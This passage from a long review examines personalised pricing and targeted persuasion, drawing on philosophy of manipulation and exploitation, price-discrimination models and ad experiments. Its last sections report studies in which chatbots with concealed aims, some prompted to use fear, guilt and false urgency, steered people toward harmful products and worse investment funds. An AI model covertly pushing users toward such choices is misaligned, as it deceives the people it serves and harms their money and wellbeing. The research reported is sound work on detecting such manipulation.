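The second row is the hardest for the hidden-influence view. On that view, an honest label removes the manipulation, yet Leon may still take the same loan at the same price. Even the unlabelled ad might stop being manipulative if everyone came to assume that lenders time their ads this way. The fourth row is also difficult, since the view counts the charity's influence as manipulation but most people would be grateful for it. Susser and colleagues accept this result because they think manipulation can be justified and still reduce a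 person's control over their own decisions. Calo's approach handles both rows more naturally, but it requires knowing what Leon would have chosen with a clear head, which is hard for an outsider to establish.

Philosophers usually describe exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen without secrecy or a trick. Leon could know exactly why he is seeing the ad, think it over calmly and accept the loan as his best remaining option. The lender would still be exploiting him if it charged $45 only because he had nowhere else to go. Exploitation differs from manipulation because it concerns what the lender takes from Leon once he is in a weak position, not how it gets his agreement.

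Whether the lender gains at Leon's expense depends on what the loan is compared with. Suppose paying the rent late would cost him $60. If he repays the loan on time, the $45 fee leaves him $15 better off than without it. If he has to extend it once for another $45, he is $30 worse off. Suppose instead that a credit union would have lent him the money for $10, given a few days to process the application. Even if he repays the lender on time, he pays $35 more than the credit union would have charged. The timing looks worst in the last comparison, because an app that predicted the shortage could have warned him while he still had time to apply.

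### Lasting and passing vulnerability

*Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) defines people as vulnerable if permanent or momentary psychological characteristics make it particularly hard for them to choose autonomously while fully aware of the consequences. The vulnerability can last for years, as with a gambling addiction or an anxiety disorder, or pass quickly, as with an anxious evening. It also depends on the setting. Low impulse control matters when a game sells extra lives, and sadness matters when people shop to feel better.

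Their definition covers only psychological characteristics, so an empty bank account does not by itself make someone vulnerable. Under it, Leon is vulnerable that evening only if the shortage makes him panic, however few options he has. The definition is too narrow for judging exploitation, because a lender can take advantage of someone who is thinking clearly but has no other way to pay the rent.

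The paper's main concern is that software can exploit a vulnerability that nobody set out to find. On a platform that optimises for engagement, the feedback loop that could fill Mara's feed with baby products would also show more posts about hopelessness to a depressed user who lingers on them. This may deepen the depression while raising engagement. The system doesn't need a column labelled "depression", because a combination of other signals can stand in for it. An auditor who checked only the inputs would miss this, so Strümke and colleagues call for methods that test whether a model treats vulnerable groups differently or has built its own internal stand-in for a condition.

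They also report that online behaviour is a poor basis for diagnosis. Models often learn from proxies, such as characteristic ways of posting, and perform poorly on people outside the original sample. Momentary states have proved harder to recognise than stable traits. These weaknesses give doctors good reason not to rely on such models, but they protect users less from advertisers, who can profit even when most predictions are wrong, as the earlier example of flagged gamblers showed.

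The distinction matters for any rule against targeting vulnerable people. A rule can list lasting conditions as forbidden categories, but no such list would include "people whose rent is due tomorrow". Temporary vulnerability is also hard to audit, since Leon would have been paid by the time an auditor checked.

### When more data help the buyer, and when they hurt

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* to study when a platform's extra knowledge works against its users. In the model, a platform sells several products and offers them to one user, one at a time. Each product is either good, worth 1 to the user at each moment, or bad, worth 0. The user does not know which products are good and learns only from bad news, which can arrive while she is using a bad product but never while she is using a good one.

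Some bad products start out "glossy", meaning that something attractive about them hides the bad news for a while. The economists' examples include mobile games that win players over with polished graphics and easy early victories. Three rates or probabilities then matter:

- $\lambda$ is the chance that a bad product starts out glossy.
- $\rho$ is the rate at which gloss fades, so it lasts $1/\rho$ on average.
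- $\gamma$ is the rate at which bad news arrives about a bad product that is no longer glossy.

The user knows that gloss exists and updates her beliefs correctly as time passes without bad news. If $\mu_0$ is her initial estimate of the chance that a product is good, and gloss never fades, then after using it for time $t$ without bad news her estimate is

$$\mu_t = \frac{\mu_0}{\mu_0 + (1-\mu_0)\left(\lambda + (1-\lambda)e^{-\gamma t}\right)}$$

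The platform always charges exactly $\mu_t$, the most the consumer is willing to pay. This rises over time because the absence of bad news suggests the product is good. Before the platform has any extra data, it offers the product she rates highest until bad news arrives, then the next highest. She sometimes overpays for a bad product and sometimes gets a bargain on a good one, and on average she breaks even.

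With enough data on similar users, the platform learns which products are glossy for the user. She doesn't realise this, so she infers nothing from what it offers. Suppose she gives each of two subscription apps, A and B, a 60% chance of being good. The platform knows that B is glossy and therefore bad. It also knows that A is not glossy, which raises A's chance of being good to 75% if half of all bad apps start out glossy. The table gives average payoffs over time, with later money discounted, when $\gamma$ and the discount rate both equal 1.

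| How long gloss lasts | App offered first | Platform's revenue | Value the user receives | User's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | A | 0.666 | 0.750 | +0.084 |
| For ever | B | **0.669** | 0 | −0.669 |
| Almost no time | A | **0.706** | 0.750 | +0.044 |
| Almost no time | B | 0.682 | 0.375 | −0.307 |

If gloss fades quickly, the platform earns more by offering A, because users would soon find out about B and stop paying. The extra data then help both sides. If gloss lasts, the platform offers B, because users will never receive bad news that makes them stop paying. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in general, the extra data raise the platform's profit either way, while users gain on average when $\rho$ is high enough and lose when it is low enough.

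In this example, the platform earns only about 0.5% more by choosing B, while the user loses everything she pays. A small commercial advantage can therefore cause a large harm. A slight change in circumstances can also prevent that harm, since the platform would go back to A if the user's initial estimate for B fell from 60% to 59%.

This is also why a wider choice can make users worse off. If all products look about equally good to the user, the platform loses almost nothing by steering her to a glossy one, so it needs only one glossy product in the range. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and beliefs close to 50%, each product has about a 25% chance of being glossy. The chance that at least one is glossy is 44% with two products, 76% with five and 94% with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, when gloss lasts long enough and users' beliefs about the products are similar enough, adding another product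 to a sufficiently large range lowers users' average welfare.

The model proves that this harm is possible but does not estimate how common it is. It includes no rival platform the user could switch to, and it depends on her never suspecting the platform. The economists note that if she did, she could treat any offer other than her own favourite as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could no longer use its private knowledge. Awareness protects her here, as Susser and colleagues would expect. It protects Leon much less, because he would still need money for rent even if he knew why an ad had appeared.

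### Selling has always exploited knowledge of the buyer

Sceptics reply that targeted influence is not new. A good salesperson notices a customer's expensive watch and hesitant voice and changes the pitch, and sceptics see no reason why this should be acceptable in a showroom but wrong online. They add that warnings about sinister new forms of advertising have appeared every decade or so, including Vance Packard's book *The Hidden Persuaders* in 1957, and that markets have survived.

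Calo answers that older selling was either personal or systematic. A salesperson could adapt to one customer but could not rebuild the showroom around him, while mass advertising reached millions with much the same message. Digital selling combines the two, which Calo calls the "systemization of the personal". This is a strong argument that sellers have gained power, but a weaker one that the wrong is of a new kind. Calo partly concedes this by adding that the practice may simply "feel different enough" to justify intervention. Buyers have also gained tools, such as phones that compare prices in the shop. Vladeck accepts Calo's main thesis in a published response, but argues that some factors may reduce the risks and that regulators can already do more about the worst abuses than Calo allows.

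Personalisation that enlarges the text for a customer with poor eyesight is also systematic, but few people would object to it. Calo therefore proposes that regulators step in only where the interests of firm and customer clearly diverge, as when a florist raises its price because it knows the buyer has just quarrelled with her spouse. But buyer and seller disagree about price in almost every sale, so this condition would also cover ordinary haggling. It works better with Calo's other condition, that the seller profits from the gap between what people would choose in their own interest and what they choose under pressure. Judging by the glossy products, one place to look for that gap is in goods whose faults become clear only after the buyer has paid for a long time.

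Lawmakers have often objected to traditional selling, so its acceptability is another questionable assumption in the sceptics' comparison. In 1972 the FTC gave people who bought from door-to-door sellers time to change their minds, partly because a seller on the doorstep takes away the buyer's choice of when to shop. The lender that reaches Leon on the night of the 24th also takes away that choice, and it has better information than a doorstep seller about when to approach.

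## Economic models of personalised prices

Economists ask a narrower question than philosophers do about sellers who know their buyers, namely who gets the value that a sale creates. A sale creates value when a buyer would pay more for a product than it costs to supply, and the price divides that value between buyer and seller. The seller's share is profit. The buyers' share is consumer surplus, the total difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay.

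### Three degrees of price discrimination

Economists still use the three degrees of price discrimination that Arthur Pigou set out in 1920. In the first degree, the seller charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. In the second, the seller offers everyone the same menu of options and prices and lets buyers choose, as when a phone maker charges extra for more memory. In the third, the seller charges different prices to groups it can tell apart, such as students and pensioners.

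Personalised pricing is a form of third-degree price discrimination with very small groups. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, quote Pigou's observation that third-degree discrimination approaches first-degree discrimination as the number of groups grows, but they doubt that sellers will ever fully reach it. Even when researchers follow the same supermarket shoppers for a long time, much of the switching between brands looks random, and sellers cannot predict it from any log.

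### Four buyers and one seller

A seller with no costs has four possible buyers, who would pay at most $10, $8, $5 and $3. If it has to set one price, it does best at $8, where it sells two units and earns $16. It would earn $10 at a price of $10, $15 at $5 and $12 at $3. The first buyer pays $2 less than her limit, so consumer surplus is $2. The last two buyers go without, although they would have paid $8 in total and supplying them costs nothing.

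If the seller can tell the top two buyers from the bottom two, it still charges the top pair $8. It charges the bottom pair $3, because two sales at $3 bring in more than one at $5. No buyer faces a higher price than before, the $5 buyer pays $2 less than the most they would have paid, and the seller earns $22. The table adds two finer ways of telling buyers apart.

| Groups the seller can tell apart | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus | Who goes without |
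|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 | $16 | $2 | The $5 and $3 buyers |
| {10, 8} and {5, 3} | $8, $3 | $22 | $4 | Nobody |
| {10}, {8, 3} and {5} | $10, $8, $5 | $23 | $0 | The $3 buyer |
| Every buyer separately | $10, $8, $5, $3 | $26 | $0 | Nobody |

In this example, coarse data help buyers, and perfect data leave them with no surplus. The third row shows that the effect also depends on how the data group buyers, because a poor grouping can leave them with no surplus and still price someone out.

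The seller could also get the result in the second row without any data. If the top two buyers need the product tomorrow and would pay at most $3 for one that arrives in two weeks, the seller can offer everyone a choice between next-day delivery for $8 and slow delivery for $3. The drawback of this approach, called second-degree price discrimination, is that the cheap version has to be worse, even if fast delivery costs the seller no more than slow delivery.

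Dubé and Misra work through a similar market with six buyers. Grouping the buyers raises consumer surplus from $3 to $4, while perfect data cut it to zero. When Dubé and Misra add a random element that the seller cannot observe to each buyer's taste, both groupings still leave buyers better off than a single price does, but the finer grouping helps them less than the coarser one.

### How far grouping can go

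Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out everything that grouping can do when there is one seller. Let $\pi^*$ be the seller's profit at its best single price, and $w^*$ the most that all buyers together would pay above cost. Some way of grouping buyers produces consumer surplus $u$ and profit $\pi$ if and only if

$$u \ge 0, \qquad \pi \ge \pi^*, \qquad u + \pi \le w^*$$

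The three limits hold because no buyer pays more than they are willing to, the seller can always ignore the data and charge one price, and the two sides cannot share more value than exists. Surprisingly, every combination of profit and consumer surplus within those limits is possible. With many buyers of each of the four types, profit per four buyers can be anywhere between $16 and $26, and consumer surplus anywhere between $0 and $10, as long as the two add up to no more than $26. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in a side claim about groupings with one fixed price each, but the main theorem stands.

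The economists' 2013 draft of the paper gives a recipe for the outcome that is best for buyers. Put all the lowest-value buyers in a group, then add just enough higher-value buyers that the seller earns the same from the lowest price as from its old single price. Repeat with the buyers who remain. With 21 buyers of each type, the recipe produces these groups:

| Group | $10 buyers | $8 buyers | $5 buyers | $3 buyers | Price | Profit | Profit if the price were $8 |
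|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 21 | $3 | $144 | $144 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 12 | 0 | $5 | $160 | $160 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $8 | $32 | $32 |

The seller earns $336, the same as it would by charging everyone $8. All 84 buyers get the product, and their total surplus is $210, compared with $42 at the single price. This result does not depend on the ties in the last two columns. If one $10 buyer moves from A to C and another from B to C, the seller strictly prefers the listed prices, and buyers' surplus falls by only $8.

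A seller that could sort its own customers would never choose these groups, because it would rather know the most each customer would pay. Someone else would have to design them, such as a platform that decides what its merchants can see. Bergemann and colleagues also point out that people willing to pay the same amount end up in different groups at random, so one buyer willing to pay $10 pays $3 and another pays $8. Buyers would therefore still have a reason to hide how much they would pay, even from a platform that wanted to help them.

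### When sellers compete

A monopolist with perfect data can capture all the consumer surplus because buyers have nowhere else to go. A 1988 model by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives gives the opposite result for two sellers. Rhodes and Zhou (2024) use it as a benchmark in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*.

In a simple model, a street has a pharmacy at each end and 100 customers spread evenly between them. Customers would pay $10 to avoid walking the whole street, $5 to avoid walking half of it, and so on. Prices are measured above cost. If each pharmacy must charge everyone the same price, both settle on $10 and earn $500 each. If one cut its price to $9, it would win five customers from the middle of the street, but 55 sales at $9 bring in only $495. If it raised its price to $11, it would lose five customers and also bring in $495.

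Now suppose both pharmacies know where each customer lives. For someone a tenth of the way along, going to the far pharmacy is $8 more trouble than going to the near one. The far pharmacy will cut its price to cost to win her, so the near one can charge her at most $8. A customer in the middle pays a price equal to cost, and nobody pays more than $10.

If only one pharmacy has the data and its rival has to post a price first, the rival does best by charging $5. The pharmacy with the data can then charge a customer next door $15 and draw customers from three-quarters of the street, including some who live closer to the rival.

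| Who personalises | Profits of the two pharmacies | Average price | Average nuisance of walking | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500 and $500 | $10.00 | $2.50 | $10 |
| One | $563 and $125 | $6.88 | $3.13 | $15 |
| Both | $250 and $250 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $10 |

Each pharmacy earns more by using the data, whatever the other does, so both use it and each earns half as much as before. This is why some economists expect personalised prices to be good for shoppers.

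The result depends on customers being spread evenly and on everyone buying. If most people live near the middle, competition already pushes the single price below $10, and those at the ends pay more once sellers know where they live. Rhodes and Zhou proved that buyers as a whole still gain from personalised prices if everyone would buy when each seller charges a single price and mild preferences are more common than strong ones.

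Personalised prices can raise profits and harm consumers when a single price would leave many people without the product. In Rhodes and Zhou's simulations with two firms and three common patterns of taste, personalised prices raised firms' profits once about 11–18% of consumers went without at the single price, and lowered consumer surplus once about 18–29% did. Between the two thresholds, firms and consumers both gained because more people bought. High costs are one reason people go without. They also mean that some people value only one firm's product above its cost, and a firm that knows this can charge them as a monopolist would.

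Rhodes and Zhou also studied markets in which only some firms can personalise, such as Amazon's site, where Amazon knows far more about shoppers than the small merchants selling similar goods. If costs are high, buyers do better than when every firm personalises and worse than when none does. If costs are low and nearly everyone buys, consumers can do worse with one informed firm out of two than in either of those cases, because that firm poaches people who would have preferred the rival's product, and total profits rise. They conclude that making data-rich firms share their data, or stopping them from personalising, can help buyers. But in the street example, sharing the data would cut a customer's average cost (price plus walk) from $10.00 to $7.50, while a ban would raise it to $12.50.

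Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues in the group's *Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026) that Rhodes and Zhou's result applies to food shops because nearly everyone buys groceries. He doesn't mention their finding about markets where only one firm is well informed, a situation that looks closer to a national chain competing with a corner shop.

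In *Dynamic Competition in the Era of Big Data*, Kehoe, Larsen and Pastorino (2022) estimated the competitive effect in dollars. They inferred buyers' tastes from 28,640 pairs of successive phone and tablet purchases on eBay, then simulated a market in which Apple and Samsung knew each buyer's past purchases and how satisfied the buyer had been. In the simulation, consumer surplus rose by about $108 per person per year, while Apple's profit fell by $83 and Samsung's by $25. Buyers who were happy with either brand gained, and those suited to only one brand lost.

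The simulation's assumptions make this result more likely. Both firms have the data, and every buyer must buy from one of them, which is close to the conditions under which Rhodes and Zhou proved that buyers gain. Kehoe and colleagues also warn that eBay's phone buyers may not resemble customers elsewhere. Their simulation estimates how large the gain from competition could be, but does not measure the effect of any actual pricing system.

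### Buyers who hide, pretend or reveal

In its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), the FTC mentions that shoppers who know a price is personalised can browse privately, use a virtual private network (which disguises where a device is), go to another shop or not buy.

Buyers who disguise their behaviour can raise prices for others. In the four-buyer market, the two richer buyers would each save $5 if their browsing looked like that of the bottom pair. But if both did this, the seller's low-price group would contain all four people, and the best price for it would be $8 again. The richer buyers would gain nothing, and the $5 and $3 buyers would lose their discount. Pricing based on past purchases can also encourage buyers to change their behaviour. For example, a pharmacy that sends coupons only to customers who are starting to shop elsewhere gives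 its regular customers a reason to do the same.

Buyers may do better by choosing what to reveal. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, found that all-or-nothing disclosure is enough when sellers compete, but that buyers facing a monopolist gain only if they can reveal part of the truth. In the example of the four buyers, anyone who proves her exact limit to a monopolist pays that amount. If buyers can instead prove only that their limit is $5 or less, the bottom two do so and pay $3, while the other two stay silent and pay $8. The buyers have then created the helpful grouping themselves. But someone with a $3 limit who could not or would not prove it would face the $8 price.

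On the street, a customer does best by telling the far pharmacy where they live and not telling the near one. The far pharmacy then offers its lowest price, while the near one knows only that the customer hasn't disclosed a location. If everyone with a strong preference does this and everyone else discloses to both, the highest price in the street falls from $10 to $5. The tactic works only if sellers learn nothing beyond what buyers choose to tell them, so it fails with a pharmacy that already has the customer's address or loyalty card.

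### Income, need and alternatives

Consumer surplus counts every dollar equally, whoever gets it. Dubé and Misra therefore also use averages that give more weight to people who gain little. Suppose a single price leaves one buyer with $9 of surplus and a poorer one with $1, and personalised prices leave each with $4. The total falls from $10 to $8, but the geometric mean rises:

$$\sqrt{9 \times 1} = 3 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sqrt{4 \times 4} = 4$$

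Someone who cares enough about inequality could prefer the second outcome. Dubé and Misra think this trade-off exists at the recruiting site whose prices they tested. The predicted total fell there, although most customers would have paid less than the best single price.

Personalised prices do favour the poor when low willingness to pay reflects low income. The $3 buyer may want the product as badly as the $10 buyer but have less money. Wagener makes this case for targeted discounts. Critics answer that a discount brings no benefit if it only lowers the price to the most a person would pay. In an example that Wagener quotes from Gavin Sicard and Hal Singer, someone who values a dozen eggs at $2.65 and pays $2.65 is no better off than without the eggs. The same is true of the $5 and $3 buyers under perfect discrimination, who finally get the product but gain nothing from it. If the seller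 sets prices for broader groups instead, the $5 buyer does gain.

Willingness to pay can also be high because a person is in trouble. Leon, the warehouse worker from the previous section, would accept a fee of almost $60 for his loan, because paying the rent late would cost him $60. A neighbour with savings would pay nothing for the same loan. A lender that knew both limits would charge more to the one with less money. If Leon had enough time to apply to a credit union that charges $10, his limit would fall to about $10, though he would be no richer.

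Alternatives have the same effect on everyday goods. Wagener argues that a shop can never charge more than a nearby competitor's price plus the customer's cost of getting there. If a nearby supermarket sells eggs for $2.60, a family that can drive there for $0.40 will pay the corner shop up to $3.00, while a family that needs a $2.00 bus ride will pay up to $4.60. Competition gives less protection to the second family, which is likely to be poorer.

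Rhodes and Zhou add that when sellers compete, the price a buyer is offered depends on how much she prefers one product to the next best, not on how much she would pay for either. A wealthy person who is equally happy with two brands can pay less than a poorer one who is attached to a single brand. Personalised prices therefore need not rise with income, and a claim that they help the poor needs evidence for each market.

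Some people object to unequal prices even when those prices help the poor. Dubé and Misra note that, in their setting, only a single price meets the "no envy" standard, under which nobody would rather have another person's deal. The grouping {10, 8} and {5, 3} fails it because the $8 buyer would rather pay the $3 that someone else pays, although nobody pays more than under the single price. Anyone who rejects that grouping as unfair has to accept that, at the single price, the two buyers in the second group go without.

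### The assumptions that decide the answer

Whether buyers gain from personalised prices depends most on how many sellers compete for them, how many people would buy at a single price, and whether every seller has the data. The accuracy of the data matters almost as much. If a seller with no costs knows only that the most a buyer will pay is somewhere between $4 and $6, it earns $4 by charging $4, but only $2.50 on average by charging $5. It therefore charges $4, and buyers pay on average about $1 less than they would have been willing to. Wagener relies on this caution, pointing out that a shop loses a few cents by guessing too low and a whole sale by guessing too high.

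Shops have less reason for this caution when margins are small, because they lose little profit on a missed sale. If the same product costs $4 to supply, the best price is $5, and half of these buyers don't buy it. Wagener's other main point, that grocers keep only about 2% of sales as profit, therefore weakens this one. Better data would also reduce the cushion. According to the FTC, the limited research suggests that buyers become less likely to benefit as the technique grows more sophisticated.

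The models also assume that people know what a product is worth to them. Matsushima (2026), in *Monopolistic personalized pricing with a data advantage and cross-market harm*, credits the legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill with the argument that the effect on buyers depends on whether willingness to pay reflects real preferences or mistakes that inflate demand. In the four-buyer market, suppose the $5 buyer has misread an ad and would get only $2 of benefit from the product. She doesn't buy at the single price of $8, but with the helpful grouping she pays $3 and loses $1. Total consumer surplus is then $1, compared with $2 under the single price. Personalised pricing does harm here because it leads people to buy when they would be better off not buying, much as glossy products with hidden faults do in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

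Most models cover one product at a time, but Matsushima's model shows that personalised prices for one product can reduce sales of another. Someone with $14 who pays $10 instead of $6 for one product has $4 left instead of $8, and can no longer afford a $6 product elsewhere. When budgets are tight enough, the sales lost in the other market can exceed those gained in the market with personalised prices, so total surplus can fall even when the personalising firm sells more.

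A regulator who writes one rule for many markets will rarely know how much the buyers in each are willing to pay. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, studies a product that costs nothing to supply when only the highest value a buyer could place on it, $\bar v$, is known. Buyers facing a monopolist can gain at most $\bar v/e$ each on average, where $e \approx 2.718$, or about $3.68 if nobody values the product above $10. They can reach this maximum without any use of individual data in a market where the seller earns just as much from a low price as from a high one.

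## Experiments that use personal data to change people's choices

A seller that knows its customers can leave the price alone and change the message. Experiments on this can measure two different effects. One is the effect of persuasion, which is the uplift from a generic message compared with no message. The other is the extra effect of knowing the person. If $Y$ is the outcome, such as the share of people who buy, then

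$$\text{extra effect of knowing the person} = Y_{\text{tailored message}} - Y_{\text{generic message}}$$

A billboard can change people's choices without using any personal data. Several of the most quoted results in this field do not measure how much more effective an advert becomes when it is tailored using personal data.

### Facebook ads matched to personality

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues describe three ad campaigns they ran, which reached about 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used likes as a proxy. They searched a database of users' likes and scores on a 100-question personality test for likes that were typical of people at either end of a trait. Fans of "Stargate" and "Computers" tended to be introverts,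 and fans of "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts. An advertiser could then reach introverts by targeting fans of "Stargate".

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for seven days. Some ads were designed to appeal to extraverts and others to introverts, and each kind was shown to both groups.

| Audience | Ad written for | Women reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 women |
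|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Introverts | 762,197 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverts | Extraverts | 762,218 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | Extraverts | 814,308 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts | Introverts | 791,270 | 90 | 11.4 |

Women who saw an ad that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched ad. Matching added about five purchases per 100,000 women. That would matter to the retailer, because about £1,920 of advertising produced 238 sales with matched ads and 152 with mismatched ones. But any particular woman was very unlikely to have changed her behaviour.

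The comparison also overstates the benefit of personality data, because the alternative was an ad written for people with the opposite personality. A business without such data would run one ad for everybody, which would probably do better than a mismatched one.

The second campaign advertised a crossword app and matched ads to people's openness to experience, which is roughly a taste for novelty over convention. Matched ads raised the odds of installing the app by 31%. Nearly all of the gain came from people low in openness, 0.96% of whom installed the app after the matched ad and 0.41% after the mismatched one. People high in openness were slightly more likely to install it after the mismatched ad, though chance could explain that difference.

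Only the third campaign compared tailoring with a company's ordinary advertising. The company already aimed its puzzle game at fans of similar games, who were introverted on average. Its standard ad began "Ready? FIRE!", and the researchers' alternative began "Phew! Hard day?" The alternative raised the odds of installing the game by 15%, compared with the 54% increase in the beauty campaign. Since both ads went to the same introverted audience, the alternative may have been a better ad regardless of personality, although Matz and colleagues cite supplementary evidence that this does not fully explain the result.

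### Did Facebook's software produce the result?

In 2018 the marketing researchers Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook's delivery system might account for these findings. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences and the ads, but Facebook chose which women within each audience saw which ad. Its software predicts who will respond to an ad and favours those people, so two ads aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people, which advertising researchers call divergent delivery.

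An invented example shows how a difference in who sees each ad could look like persuasion. Suppose regular make-up buyers purchase at a rate of 30 per 100,000 and everyone else at 5 per 100,000, whichever ad they see. If regular buyers make up 40% of the introverts who see the quiet ad but only 20% of those who see the lively one, the quiet ad gets 15 purchases per 100,000 (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5) and the lively ad gets 10 (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5). That is about the average gap in the beauty campaign, even though the choice of ad had no effect on anyone's purchases in this example.

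In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that delivery software can threaten the validity of field studies, but thought it unlikely to explain their pattern of results. The table partly supports them, because each audience bought more after seeing the ad written for it. If one ad had simply attracted better customers, it would have sold more to both audiences. Delivery alone could have produced this pattern only if the software found likely buyers for the quiet ad among introverts and for the lively ad among extraverts. That is possible, since it makes a separate prediction for each ad.

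The click data are harder to reconcile with persuasion. Matched and mismatched ads drew clicks at the same rate, 0.33%. Of the women who clicked, 4.6% bought something after a matched ad and 3.0% after a mismatched one, although both led to the same online shop. Either the mood of the ad stayed with the women after they clicked, or the two types of ad drew clicks from different kinds of women. To tell which, an experimenter would have to assign each person to an ad at random before the delivery software selected who would see it. The campaigns also had no group that saw no ad, so they cannot show how many of the beauty retailer's 390 buyers would have bought anyway.

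### Messages that a language model tailors

Writing a different ad for every type of person used to be expensive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, used ChatGPT to write messages for four studies with 1,788 people in total. The personalised messages were more influential than the non-personalised ones across different subjects, including consumer products and climate action. Because ChatGPT wrote both kinds, the comparison measures the added effect of personalisation, though in surveys rather than in shops.

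Political experiments have found less effect from using personal data. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages on political issues for 8,587 people, using the demographic and political details of some of them. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that political microtargeting (tailoring messages to individuals or small groups) adds little. In contrast, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a modest advantage for political ads matched to personality, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the advantage persisted despite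 warning pop-ups.

These results can all be right, because tailoring helps only when people respond differently to the same message. Suppose message A moves young people by 8 points and old people by 2, and message B does the reverse. In a population that is half young and half old, sending everyone A moves opinion by 5 points on average, while sending each group its own message moves it by 8. If A moves both groups by 8, knowing people's ages doesn't help. A 2023 experiment by Tappin and others found both situations. Random and optimised messages alike changed opinions on a universal basic income, but only microtargeted messages clearly changed a view related to immigration.

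Personal information seemed to make GPT-4 more persuasive in debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, randomly paired 900 people with a human or GPT-4 for a short online debate. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates with a human without the facts. Without them, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a person.

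The 81% estimate combines the effects of replacing a human opponent with a model and giving the opponent personal information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the information. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Participants supplied the facts about themselves, whereas a seller working from an activity log might have to infer them. When Gemini guessed people's education, employment and party from the ads they saw, it did only a few points better than always choosing the most common answer.

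There is some evidence that personalisation makes messages more persuasive, but it is mixed, and where the extra effect appears it is usually small compared with that of a good argument. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that in large experiments published in 2025 by Hackenburg and others, AI persuaded people mainly by giving them more factual information, and personalisation contributed little. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that studies disagree partly because researchers define personalisation differently.

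### Advisers with a concealed aim

A chatbot can mislead users without having a profile of them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine either buying something or handling an emotional problem. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping scenarios, the harmful options were products that did not exist, were excessive or would make the buyer dependent on them. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser and rated them again.

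One adviser tried to help the user. A second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim and a list of psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the second adviser, 60% with the third and 28% with the helpful one (36% in the abstract). In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42%, 42% and 13% respectively.

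A later version of the analysis reports that the hidden aims multiplied the odds of a harmful shift by 5.2 to 8.0. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 61% chance is odds of about 1.6 and a 28% chance is odds of about 0.4. A fivefold rise in odds can therefore mean that the share of people who make the worse choice doubles or triples.

In the financial scenarios, 32% of the helpful adviser's users switched to the best option, compared with about 5% of users of the other two advisers. Some of the gap between the groups thus comes from good advice, but nobody can say how much because no group decided alone.

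In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave people a choice between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The influence was just as strong when participants knew the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Paid human advisers also swayed people, but less effectively.

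Neither experiment isolates the effect of personal data, but both show that a seller can cause a lot of harm just by setting an assistant's goal. Limits on collecting activity logs would not prevent that harm. In the Sabour experiment, giving the adviser a list of psychological tactics did not raise the rate of harmful shifts. Most people rated the advisers with hidden aims as helpful (87% for the simpler adviser in the financial scenarios). Only 13% of the simpler adviser's users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% for the adviser with tactics.

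### Ten thousand people and fictitious products

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran a much larger test with Gemini 3 Pro. Their 10,101 participants in Britain, the US and India considered a public policy, a choice of investment funds or a choice of food supplements. The control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Everyone else had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of pushing one side. Half of its prompts called for tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency, and the other half prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing information.

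The table shows where the conversations had a clearly different effect from the cards.

| Subject | Strengthened an existing view | Reversed a view | Got people to agree to act | Got people to give up money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes, both prompts | Yes, both prompts | Yes, both prompts (sign a petition) | No (donate) |
| Investments | Yes, especially with tactics | Yes, both prompts | No (see an adviser) | Yes, both prompts (stake a bonus) |
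| Supplements | Less than the cards, without tactics | Only with tactics | No (consult a health adviser) | No (pay for a trial) |

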